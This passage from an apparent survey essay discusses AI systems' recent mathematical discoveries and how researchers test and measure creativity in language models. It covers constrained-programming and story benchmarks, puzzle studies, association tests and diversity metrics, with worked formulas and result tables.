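| Each output has degree 7 or less | 360 | 1,329 |
| The outputs have degrees 7, 6 and 4 | 239 | 679 |
| Only the 16 terms in the actual map occur | 16 | at most 17 |

As with the nine-dot puzzle, much of the difficulty lay in choosing the space to search. A patient person who knew the right 16 terms might have found the coefficients with a computer algebra program. But there are a great many possible symmetries and choices of terms, and nobody knew which would work, or whether any would.

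### Where the map comes from

Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues don't explain the coefficients. Tao does more to explain them in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, where he builds the map from the multiplication of simple polynomials. Multiplying a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic Q = cs² + dst + et² gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, any of which could be L, with the other two multiplied together as Q. So three different inputs give the same output, and multiplication is not invertible.

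It can still be invertible locally. Multiplying L by a number and dividing Q by the same number leaves the product unchanged, so Tao removes this freedom by requiring the resultant, an expression in the coefficients, to equal 1. This also ensures that L and Q share no root. A very small change to the cubic then moves its roots very slightly, and it stays clear which one belongs to L. This could become unclear only if a root of L met a root of Q, which the condition rules out.

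This is almost a counterexample, but a counterexample's inputs must range over ordinary three-dimensional space. L and Q have five coefficients between them. The resultant condition removes one degree of freedom and fixing one coefficient of the cubic removes another, which leaves a curved three-dimensional set inside a five-dimensional space. When Tao fixes the coefficient of s²t at 1, this set is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and three coordinates x, y and z describe it completely. There is usually no reason for such a set to have this property. Tao shows by calculation that this one does, and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

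In these coordinates L is xs + (1 + xy)t, which accounts for one of the expressions that keep recurring in the map. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

and the three points that collide are its three factorings. The point (0, 0, −1/4) has L = t, and (1, −3/2, 13/2) has L = s − t/2. The third point has the remaining factor, with its sign reversed. What looked like a coincidence among fractions is the fact that a product of three things can be split into one and two in three ways.

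Tao worked this out after the announcement, building on a geometric explanation that was already circulating. His work doesn't show how Fable found the map. Soon afterwards, SonOfLilit wrote in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* that many people had asked to see the model's reasoning and that nobody had published it. The post describes an attempt to reconstruct a route to the map, in which one copy of Fable received the result and wrote a guide that didn't give the answer away, a second copy tried to follow the guide, and the user added or removed hints. A successful run shows that a model can reach the map with suitable help, but the help came from a copy that already knew the answer.

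An OpenAI model without web search also reached essentially the same map. Unless the map was in its training data, this makes it less likely that the discovery was a fluke. It may also mean that few maps this simple meet the conditions.

### A new kind of code

The Unique Games Conjecture is about satisfying many constraints. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it, roughly, as the claim that a problem of this kind can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough. The problem involves a network of points, each of which needs one of a fixed number of colors. Every link has a rule that determines the color at one end from the color at the other. If all the rules can hold together, finding a coloring is easy, because we can try each color for one point and follow the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that if a few of the rules have to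 fail, no efficient method can find good colorings in general, or even distinguish a network where nearly all the rules can hold from one where hardly any can. This assumes that P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe.

OpenAI released a proof on October 6, 2026, as one of 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the reaction of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz. She had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, which stores information with so much redundancy that a test can detect errors by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction. It differs from the long code and the short code, which researchers already knew well.

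She was much less impressed by the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and she had to ask an AI model to assemble some of the main claims from different places in the text. But the proof has a Lean certificate, so readers' trouble with the paper is no reason to doubt the theorem. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

### The elliptic-curve records

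An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, except for certain choices of a and b. Some of these equations have infinitely many solutions in fractions, and simple rules generate all of them from a few starting solutions. The rank is the number of independent starting solutions that each generate infinitely many others. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and that record stood until 2024, when he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29.

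In August 2026 Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell presented curves of rank at least 30 and then 31, within a few days. Bischoff writes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that they used an internal version of Claude and "a relatively simple prompt", though both already knew the field well. Their work met Epoch AI's challenge, and other people have since reached rank 32. The answer is easy to write down but practically impossible to guess. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) gives an equation whose two large coefficients have 71 and 106 digits, followed by 32 independent solutions.

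According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the microchip engineer and amateur number theorist Samuel Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32. The curves were not chosen at random. All the new records rely on a technique from 2006, when Elkies found that slicing a particular surface in the right way produces curves of high rank. His was the only useful surface for a long time, but Li has found several more since August.

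Epoch AI had hoped that an AI solution would come from "a useful new idea". By the column's account, no such idea appeared. Lewis Combes, one of the mathematicians who found a curve of rank 32, had half expected a new record every week, which would have been a sign that somebody had an unpublished general method, but the records stopped. The verifier worked correctly, but it could only establish that a curve had the required solutions, not whether the curve came from a new idea or a long search with an old one. People's past failures to solve the problem turned out to be poor evidence that it required a new idea.

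### Ideas, patience and understanding

The rank records support the view that AI mostly does patient work that mathematicians find too tedious. The mathematician Andrej Dujella called AI "a real participant in the search", but pointed out that a human built the essential geometric object two decades ago. Budd and Scarfe had made a more general argument in January 2026. They accept that external constraints make AI systems more creative within a domain, but argue that the understanding in those constraints comes from outside the system, while people have enough taste to supply their own constraints.

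This describes the elliptic curves well, since Elkies had done much of the work with his surface before any model started. It describes the Unique Games proof poorly, because neither Khot's problem nor Lean's rules of proof contained the new code, and an expert who knew the existing codes found it alien. The code's value comes from proving the theorem rather than from its strangeness.

It is harder to tell how the model found the Jacobian map. Tao's count makes blind trial and error very unlikely, but the model could have made a long series of educated guesses about symmetry, each followed by algebra that a person would have given up on. Without seeing the model's reasoning, we can't say how much of the discovery came from insight and how much from persistence. The two may not be so different, since a mathematician's insight may also come after months of failed attempts.

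A different objection is that the debate pays too much attention to theorems. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. One of Bessis's own best theorems was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a language that made it simple. One of those definitions later helped him settle the classical K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. That result made his reputation, but he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics.

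Bessis wrote in April 2026, before any of these results, but they strengthen his argument. Aaronson reported in October that humans apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs yet. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous claim about the distribution of prime numbers, followed a month later. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge obtained the proof from Anthropic's models and that it runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take 201 days to read at one line per second without sleeping.

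Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that Aaronson thinks people are no longer the main provers of theorems. Bessis could agree and still say that the most important part of mathematics is unaffected. The Jacobian case gives that view some support. The formula settled the conjecture in a few lines, but it looked like a miracle until Tao explained it, using a chatbot to confirm some of the calculations.

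But Bessis's distinction still allows machines to contribute ideas as well as theorems. A new code is closer to one of his definitions than to a routine proof, and other mathematicians may be able to use it once they understand it. Moshkovitz expected that there was a lot to learn "from the aliens". Bessis also wants proofs to make things clearer, which a search can't ensure. A verifier can confirm that a proof is correct, but there is no comparable test for clarity, so if a system learns only from the verifier, its training doesn't particularly favor proofs that people can follow.

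## Tests of creative problem solving under constraints

A question is a poor test of creativity if a model can answer it from memory. Open mathematical problems avoid this, but most models can't solve any of them, so they don't help much in comparing models. Researchers therefore take easier problems and make remembered answers less useful. They forbid the usual solution, add conditions until no existing text is likely to meet them all, or write puzzles whose answer depends on a connection few people would make.

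None of these changes guarantees that a right answer is creative. A model may still find it by trial and error, or because it has seen the puzzle before.

### Banning the usual solution

NeoCoder, the programming test by Lu and colleagues, has 199 problems from the easiest level of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Each comes with 30 correct solutions by human programmers. The bans come from a procedure called denial prompting:

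1. GPT-4 writes a program for the problem.
2. GPT-4 lists the techniques in that program, choosing from a menu of 34 entries such as "for loop", "recursion" and "sorting".
3. The software picks one of these techniques at random and adds a ban on it to the problem.
4. GPT-4 tries again under the new ban, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

One problem gives a list of numbers and asks the programmer to pair them as points on a plane so that a path through the points is as short as possible. The natural approach is to sort the list and loop through it. The procedure banned `for` loops, then `if` statements, `while` loops, sorting and tuples. Only 97 of the 199 problems have all five bans, because GPT-4's solutions sometimes contained no new technique to ban.

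Every model then gets the same problems with the same bans. The bans target techniques that GPT-4 tends to use, so some may forbid techniques that another model would not have used anyway.

Lu and colleagues score each program in two ways. The convergent score is 1 if the program passes all the test examples and avoids every banned technique, and 0 otherwise. For the divergent score, let T be the techniques in the program and H all the techniques in the 30 human solutions. The score is

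|T \ H| / |T|

which is the share of the program's techniques that none of the 30 people used. Multiplying the two scores gives a combined score, so a program that fails or breaks a ban gets zero however unusual it is.

In one case, GPT-4 used three techniques after a single ban, one of which, recursion, was absent from the human solutions. Its divergent score was therefore 1/3, but the program failed the convergent test, so its combined score was 0 × 1/3 = 0. Without any ban, GPT-4 solved the same problem correctly but used only techniques that people had used, so that answer also scored zero.

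The averages for GPT-4, in percent, were:

| Bans | Avoids every banned technique | Correct and within the bans | Techniques absent from human solutions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 75.4 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 46.0 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 1.6 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 |

Lu and colleagues see the rise in new techniques as evidence that models look for more creative solutions under unusual constraints. Some of the rise is probably automatic, since the bans remove common techniques. Broken programs also count towards it, and a nonsensical program would get a perfect divergent score, as *CreativityPrism* (2025) points out. The combined score avoids this problem but is based on very few programs. With one ban, 8.1% of 199 is about 16 programs, and with three bans only three programs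 were left, so the small peak at one ban could easily be due to chance.

Without bans, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B came close to GPT-4's combined score, but they dropped to zero within two bans. Llama 3 wrote correct programs more often than GPT-4 when nothing was banned (19.2% against 16.2%). Lu and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had been trained on Codeforces problems and their solutions. If so, the bans worked as intended by making memorized solutions useless.

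More searching helped a little. Lu and colleagues tested a small model, CodeGemma-7B, with a method that explores many partial programs and uses test results to choose which to continue. Without bans, its rate of correct programs rose from 1.5% to 12.1%, and its share of new techniques rose from 5.2% to 13.0%. With three bans, its combined score stayed at zero.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because it relies on existing human solutions, not on programmers attempting the problems under the bans. Lu and colleagues counted how many of these solutions happened to avoid the banned techniques. By this measure, people did far better than the models until the third ban, but the collection contained only correct human solutions, while the models' failures counted against them. The count is more useful as evidence that many of the problems can be solved under the bans. After three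 bans, the human rate is also close to zero, so some of the hardest versions may have no solution.

These results are out of date. GPT-4 failed five out of six of the site's easiest problems before any ban, so its scores don't show how well models that can refute the Jacobian conjecture would do.

The MacGyver dataset, which Yufei Tian and colleagues released in 2024, contains problems that call for unconventional uses of everyday objects, much like making coffee without a coffee maker. Each problem has a single constraint. People have to judge the answers because no program can check whether, for example, a sock would make a good coffee filter.

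### Adding conditions to a story

A model asked to write a story about a dragon can adapt one of the many dragon stories in its training data. Fewer of those stories also involve love and the sea, and probably none would meet 39 conditions. In *CS4*, Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024) therefore tested creativity by adding conditions to story prompts, which let them avoid searching the training data for copies.

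The test used 100 story ideas, each with 39 constraints produced by GPT-4. GPT-4 made up the constraints for half of the ideas and extracted them from a human-written story for each of the others. One idea was about two people trying to keep their relationship intact as they age. Its constraints included a small coastal town, one career in science and one in the arts, flashbacks to their youth, and a 40th anniversary. Each model got the first 7 constraints, then 15, 23, 31 and all 39.

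GPT-4 first wrote a basic story without seeing the constraints, and the model under test then had to revise it to meet them in about 500 words. Starting from an existing story made the results easier to compare and made it harder for a model to recite a memorized one. GPT-3.5 then judged which constraints each revised story met and how coherent it was. The quality score is the share of constraints met multiplied by the coherence score, so a story that meets 60% of its constraints and gets 80% for coherence scores 0.48.

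All six models were small ones, with about seven billion parameters. On the constraints taken from human stories, they scored as follows:

| Model | Quality with 7 constraints | Quality with 39 constraints | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Instruct | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| LLaMA-2 Chat | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| OLMo Base | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| OLMo SFT | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
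| OLMo Instruct | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Every model got worse as constraints were added, but in different ways. When the number of constraints rose from 7 to 23, LLaMA-2's stories stayed about as coherent but met roughly 25% fewer of the constraints. A model can also do the opposite, including every required event but without proper transitions.

Atmakuru and colleagues treat a small drop as a sign of creativity. The drop alone is a bad measure, because a model that performs badly from the start has less room to drop. OLMo Base, for example, had the second smallest drop but by far the worst stories.

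The three OLMo models provide some evidence about copying. OLMo Instruct, which is OLMo SFT with further training on human preferences, led OLMo SFT by 0.16 with 7 constraints but by only 0.04 with 39. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that preference training helps a model choose good stories from those it has seen, which is not useful when none of them meets the constraints. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they did not compare the outputs with the training data. OLMo Instruct also wrote a median of 843 words, well over the limit, which gave it more room to meet the constraints.

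Atmakuru and colleagues did not test human writers, so it is also unclear how well a person would do. Constraints taken from a finished story must be compatible, because the story meets them all. But the researchers deliberately chose long stories as their sources, while the models had only about 500 words, or 13 per constraint.

### Insight or brute force

A solver can meet every condition of a puzzle without any insight, by trying all the possibilities. Han, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, therefore looked at how models reached their answers. They took the hardest puzzles from Braingle, a website where users rate brainteasers, and removed the ambiguous ones, which left 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles. They call a solution brute force if it goes through the possibilities until one works, and creative if it uses an insight to simplify the problem.

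In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, up to a million. The first clues imply that Sandy has 5/7 as much as Sue. The last clue is that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. OpenAI's model o3 worked out the ratio, then searched the roughly 140,000 possible amounts until it found $384,615 for Sandy and $538,461 for Sue.

When the researchers told it to avoid brute force, o3 found a way to write the last clue as algebra. Suppose Sue's amount has n digits, with a first digit d followed by the number R. Then

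Sue = d × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + R

Sandy = 10R + d

and because Sandy has 5/7 of Sue's amount,

65R = d × (5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7)

The right-hand side must be divisible by 65. For amounts up to a million, this happens only when n = 6 and d = 5, which gives R = 38,461. The insight leaves only a few cases to check.

With an ordinary request to reason step by step, o3 solved 80% of the mathematical puzzles and 68% of the logical ones. It solved 66% of the 50 hardest mathematical puzzles and 50% of the 50 hardest logical ones. o3 used brute force on 13% of the mathematical puzzles and 18% of the logical ones, compared with 41% and 39% for DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model. The website's human solutions used brute force on 13% of the mathematical puzzles and 10% of the logical ones.

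Models often used brute force when the human solution had a shortcut, but this partly depended on the instructions. When o3 was given a hint and asked to reason rigorously, its brute-force rates fell to 7% and 6%, slightly lower than those of the human solutions to the same puzzles.

These percentages are not fully reliable because o3 classified the solutions, including its own. It also saw only the finished solutions, which may leave out some of what the solver tried. This is true of the human solutions too, since someone who posts a neat explanation online may have found the answer by guessing.

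Brute force was sometimes the sensible choice too. In one logic puzzle, three students each take three of four subjects, so there are only 4³ = 64 possibilities, which a computer can check in an instant. Checking them all may not be creative, but it doesn't show that the solver would have lacked insight if the puzzle had required it.

Han and colleagues found that models did worst on puzzles that require spotting a pattern. One of these describes a five-letter word: "Multiply my fifth by two and you have my first." The solver has to think of letters as Roman numerals, and trying numbers doesn't help much before then. The word is "civil", whose fifth letter, L, is 50 and whose first, C, is 100.

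### Connecting distant facts

Psychologists have long tested such connections with puzzles like "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". The Remote Associates Test consists of these puzzles. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 93.3% on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.7%. GPT-4o, from 2024, also scored 93.3%, so the test no longer distinguishes between strong models.

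Harder puzzles come from "What? Where? When?", a Russian television quiz in which teams of six have a minute to agree on an answer. For *CRESOWLVE*, Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,789 of its questions. They removed those that needed a picture or an object, or that depended on Russian language and culture, and translated the rest into English. After a manual check, they had 2,061 questions that require a creative connection and 352 that mostly require facts.

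One question describes a gift that Thomas Jefferson received in Paris, which French craftsmen had made from African materials. Two parts are missing, and someone may have removed them to spare the representative of a young republic embarrassment. The task is to name the missing parts. They are the white and black kings from a chess set. One model answered "chains and shackles", which fits the clues about Africa and embarrassment but misses the connection between a republic and kings.

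Models from 2025 and early 2026 had these scores on the creative questions, in percent:

| Model and reasoning effort | English, exact match | English, AI judge | Russian, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 25.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-5.4, none | 9.4 | 21.0 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 17.8 | 53.5 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 46.4 | 67.5 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 51.3 | 76.0 | 85.7 |

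Reasoning more than doubled GPT-5.4's score in the eyes of the AI judge. This suggests that finding an unusual connection is partly a search.

All the models did better on the factual questions, even after Ismayilzada and colleagues matched the two sets for difficulty. In English the gap ranged from 6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 17 for Mistral Large 3. The most common errors were missing the connection and misreading a clue, while made-up facts were fairly rare. The number of facts or fields of knowledge a question involved made no measurable difference.

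The boundary between the two sets is blurry, though. GPT-4o sorted the questions, and when two of the researchers sorted a sample of 50 again, the overall agreement was 77%. There is also no proper human score for comparison. Expert teams answered every question at least once, but we can't infer from this how often a typical team would succeed.

### Questions the model has seen before

Gemini 3.1 Pro's Russian scores may be inflated because the original questions have been online for years. Ismayilzada and colleagues took 580 questions that the model had answered correctly in Russian but not in English. They had GPT-4o reword each one and asked Gemini to pick out the original from four options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. More natural wording in the originals could explain some of this gap, but the model had probably seen many of the questions in training.

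The 580 questions were the most suspicious ones, so the result doesn't show how much of the whole test Gemini had seen. Ismayilzada and colleagues also point out that the same model scored higher when it reasoned more, which memory alone would not obviously explain. But reasoning may also help a model recall an answer. The gap between factual and creative questions is better evidence, because both kinds came from the same public database.

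### Loopholes and unreliable judges

A model can obey a constraint without doing what the constraint was meant to require. In the NeoCoder problem about points, a program could comply with the ban on sorting by putting the numbers in a heap, a structure that returns them in order. This might be a clever solution or a loophole, depending on whether the ban was meant to exclude only explicit sorting or any method of putting the numbers in order. In CS4, the constraints that all three OLMo models met usually concerned specific events or tone, which a model could copy into the story. All three failed when a constraint involved interactions between characters or plot lines.

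Judges also miss violations. In a pilot study, GPT-4 detected 94% of the techniques that a human programmer found in NeoCoder solutions. A lenient judge's errors matter most when few answers are right. After five bans, 14.4% of GPT-4's programs seemed to comply. If every program that broke a ban used one banned technique, and the judge missed 6% of these programs, the true figure would be about 9%.

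Even with newer judges, results can depend heavily on which model does the judging. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) measured how often models broke a constraint they could still recall, in conversations that put them under pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 18% when a Claude Opus model judged and 54% when GPT-5.4 did. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates were 75% and 99%, respectively.

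Giving the judge a reference answer should help, as long as that answer is correct. When Han and colleagues showed models a flawed solution and a correct one but told them the correct one was wrong, the models usually agreed.

### Creativity or competence

Lu and colleagues attributed GPT-4's low scores to a lack of creativity rather than poor programming, because people had found solutions that the model had not. But GPT-4 used the banned technique in a quarter of its programs after only one ban. It may have found no alternative, or it may have failed to follow the instruction. The conversations in which models broke constraints they could recall show that a model can know a rule and still not follow it. Atmakuru and colleagues admit a similar weakness in CS4, where a model that writes original stories but follows instructions badly would get a low score.

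High scores are just as ambiguous. A model that meets all 39 constraints may mainly be good at keeping track of a list. Writing the ten-condition poem would also require that ability, but having it doesn't show that the model can find an answer when every familiar approach fails.

A better test would change only the creative step. Ismayilzada and colleagues tried this in a small experiment that paired plain questions with cryptic versions. One plain question asks who received the Gerty Spies Award and the August Bebel Prize. Its cryptic version describes someone who "masks himself" to unmask the world, and identifies the two awards only through hints about their namesakes. The answer to both is Günter Wallraff, a German undercover journalist. A model that answers only the plain question has the relevant knowledge but fails to connect the hints to it.

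They kept only the pairs on which Gemini 3 Flash solved the plain version and failed the cryptic one, which left 7 out of 100. Because these questions were selected to be hard for that model, other models would need to be tested on them before any comparison. The cryptic versions may also have more than one good answer. Gemini answered the Wallraff question with Subcomandante Marcos, the masked Mexican rebel leader, who doesn't fit the hints about the awards. But another answer might fit every clue and still be marked wrong by a test that accepts only one solution.

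## Measuring originality and variety in a model's answers

Open-ended prompts, like a request for metaphors about time, have no answer key. Researchers instead score the answers using measures such as the distance between words, the overlap with existing text or a judge's opinion. Many of these measures apply to one response at a time, so they may capture originality but not variety.

### Two tests from psychology

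Listing uses for a brick is an example of the Alternate Uses Task, one of the most common tests of divergent thinking. Building a house is a typical answer, and *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a paperweight as a more creative one. Scorers usually look at the number of ideas (fluency), the number of different kinds of idea (flexibility), originality, and the amount of detail (elaboration). According to *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue*, some researchers judge originality by collecting ratings from experts or laypeople, and others by comparing the answers with standard norms.

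The task is a worse test of models than of people. A model will list as many uses as the user wants, in as much detail, so its fluency and elaboration mostly reflect the instructions. Its training data may also include the test and people's answers from the web. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, describe mixed results from earlier work. In one experiment, people did better than GPT-3.5. In another, which used a different scoring method, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than the average person.

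Even for people, it is unclear how well the task measures creativity outside the laboratory. *The Role of Semantic Associations* mentions several studies with moderate to large correlations between test scores and real achievements in the arts and sciences. But *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* cites two meta-analyses that found correlations of only about 0.17 and 0.22 with self-reported achievements.

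The Divergent Association Task (DAT), from 2021, needs no human raters. A person names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program then looks up an embedding for each noun, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning, based on the words that tend to appear near it. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is close to 1 for words with similar uses and close to 0 for unrelated words. For n words, the score is

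DAT = 100 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))

where the sum covers every pair of different words in both orders. This is 100 times the average distance between two words in the list. "Rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer", so they raise the score more. Researchers usually score the first seven valid nouns, which form 21 pairs, but Zhuo and colleagues used all ten, which form 45. A list with an average cosine of 0.2 scores 80, and the 26,585 people in their data averaged 80.9.

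Recent models score much higher than most people. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, GPT-5.4 averaged 91.7, about two standard deviations above the human average of 78.4 in the study that introduced the test.

But a high score does not require imagination. The same paper describes a simple program that starts with a random noun and keeps adding whichever noun is least similar to those already chosen. It averaged 94.1, higher than both people and models. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary database. These random lists scored higher than every family of models they tested when scored with their preferred embeddings, which are less sensitive to rare words than the usual ones.

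Nakajima and colleagues concluded that the DAT measures novelty but not appropriateness, the other half of the standard definition of creativity. In their version, the ten nouns must also relate to a given word. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A model's lists count only if they are closer to the given words than random nouns would be, so a model can't succeed by choosing nouns at random.

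### The same unusual words every time

The DAT compares only the words within each list, so a model can get an excellent score by giving almost the same list each time. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "ocean" in more than 90% of the lists from GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 model. GPT-4, which scored higher than the average person, put "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word among 100,000 people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of their lists.

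Newer models also repeat words across lists, but the words are rarer. GPT-5.4, the top scorer of 55 models in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, used "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40, even at a temperature of 2. GPT-5.4 used only 98 different words out of 400. Command R+, an older model from Cohere, ranked 14th on the DAT but used 351 different words.

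GPT-5.4's list is impressive as a single answer, since "quasar" is far in meaning from "moss" and "anvil". The paper calls the ability to produce such an answer point creativity, and contrasts it with distributional creativity, the ability to give different responses when someone repeats the request. Models with higher DAT scores tended to do better at creative writing, but the scores' correlations with two measures of variety were only 0.30 and 0.06, neither statistically significant. These figures come from 25 and 27 models, too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the correlations are too weak for the DAT to replace a direct measure of variety.

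### Overlap with the web, surprise and AI judges

Word lists are a narrow kind of creative work. To score a whole story or idea, researchers can check how much of its wording already exists. The Creativity Index does this by searching a large collection of web text for runs of words from the response. For a given length L, it calculates the share of words that are not part of any matching run of L or more words, and it averages this share over several values of L. A story copied from the web would score close to 0, and one with no matching runs would score 1.

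Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A model's perplexity on a text would be 10 if it gave every token a probability of one in ten. Researchers can also look for common sentence patterns, such as the statement in AI-written plots that somebody's life "takes a turn when" she meets someone, or ask an AI model to judge the work.

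Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that made NeoCoder, compared these four methods in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*. They collected more and less creative examples of three kinds: movie plots by people and by AI, unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems, and accepted and rejected research papers with similar soundness and presentation scores. A useful measure should separate the two groups in each case.

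| Examples | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts with a common sentence pattern | AI judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots by people | 0.72 | 7.03 | 77.3% | 2.69 |
| Plots by AI | 0.53 | 7.36 | 96.7% | 2.02 |
| Unconventional solutions | 0.76 | 13.98 | 38.7% | 3.02 |
| Conventional solutions | 0.75 | 14.11 | 31.9% | 2.60 |
| Accepted papers | 0.71 | 8.62 | 54.6% | 2.84 |
| Rejected papers | 0.71 | 8.50 | 63.2% | 2.85 |

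No measure worked for plots, solutions and papers alike. The Creativity Index clearly separated the plots but not the solutions or papers, probably because it detects unusual wording, and a new idea can be written in ordinary words. Its results also depend on the choice of L. With one collection of web text, the gap between human and AI plots shrank from 0.18 to 0.05 when Lu and colleagues included longer runs of words. Perplexity barely separated any of the groups.

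The AI judge did better on average but was unreliable in individual cases. When it assessed the same item three times, its verdicts were consistent only 40% of the time. In about 20% of cases, it contradicted itself when asked whether a solution was "unconventional" rather than "conventional". Its scores for the papers' contributions correlated at only 0.16 with the reviewers' scores. When Lu and colleagues required at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, only 3 of the 150 human plots passed. None of the AI plots passed, so this result may reflect a harsh cutoff more than an inability to rank plots.

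The labels are also imperfect. Lu and colleagues counted every human plot as creative and every AI plot as uncreative, and treated a paper's acceptance at a conference as evidence of creativity. When they asked people to pick the more creative item in 30 pairs from each collection, the choices matched the labels 73% of the time, so some of the measures' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

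### Ten metaphors for time

To measure variety, we have to take several answers to the same request and compare them.

Suppose a model gives ten metaphors: "Time is a river" seven times, "Time is a thief" twice and "Time is a loom" once. The simplest approach is to look for repeated words. Distinct-n does this for runs of n words:

Distinct-n = different runs of n words / all runs of n words

The ten metaphors contain 40 words, six of them distinct, so Distinct-1 is 6/40 = 0.15. They contain 30 pairs of adjacent words, five of them distinct, so Distinct-2 is 5/30, or about 0.17.

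Self-BLEU looks at overlap between answers. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short runs of words a text shares with reference texts. Each answer takes a turn as the text, with the others as references, and the results are averaged over all k answers:

Self-BLEU = (1/k) × Σ BLEU(answerᵢ, all other answers)

With runs of up to four words, each river answer and each thief answer scores 1 because it has an exact copy. The loom answer scores 0 because no other answer contains all four of its words in order. The average is 0.9, and a lower score on this measure means more variety.

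Neither measure distinguishes new ideas from new wording. "Time is a river" and "The hours flow by like water" express the same idea but share no words, so their Distinct-1 score is 1. The score falls to 5/8 for "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief", which express different ideas in mostly the same words.

Embedding similarity is meant to solve this problem by comparing meanings. A program computes an embedding eᵢ for each whole answer and averages the cosine over all pairs:

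mean similarity = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), for i < j

Ten answers form 45 pairs. In the example, both answers are rivers in 21 pairs and thieves in one, so 22 pairs have a similarity of 1. If every other pair has a similarity of 0.5, the mean is (22 × 1 + 23 × 0.5) / 45 = 0.74. The 0.5 is invented, and the real value would depend on the embedding model. Two answers may also have a high similarity just because they are about the same topic.

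A third approach is to sort the answers into groups that express the same idea. The number of groups is the count of distinct answers, here three. But the count would also be three if the answers were split almost evenly, so it says nothing about how much the river dominates. Semantic entropy does take this into account. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

H = −Σ p ln p

with the sum over all groups. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Entropy is hard to picture, but raising e to the power H converts it into a number of equally common answers. Since e to the power 0.80 is about 2.2, the ten metaphors are about as varied as a set with 2.2 equally common ideas.

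The measures can disagree about which of two sets is more varied:

| Measure | Seven rivers, two thieves, one loom | Five rivers, five thieves | Ten different metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Distinct answers | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
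| Equally common answers | 2.2 | 2.0 | 10 |

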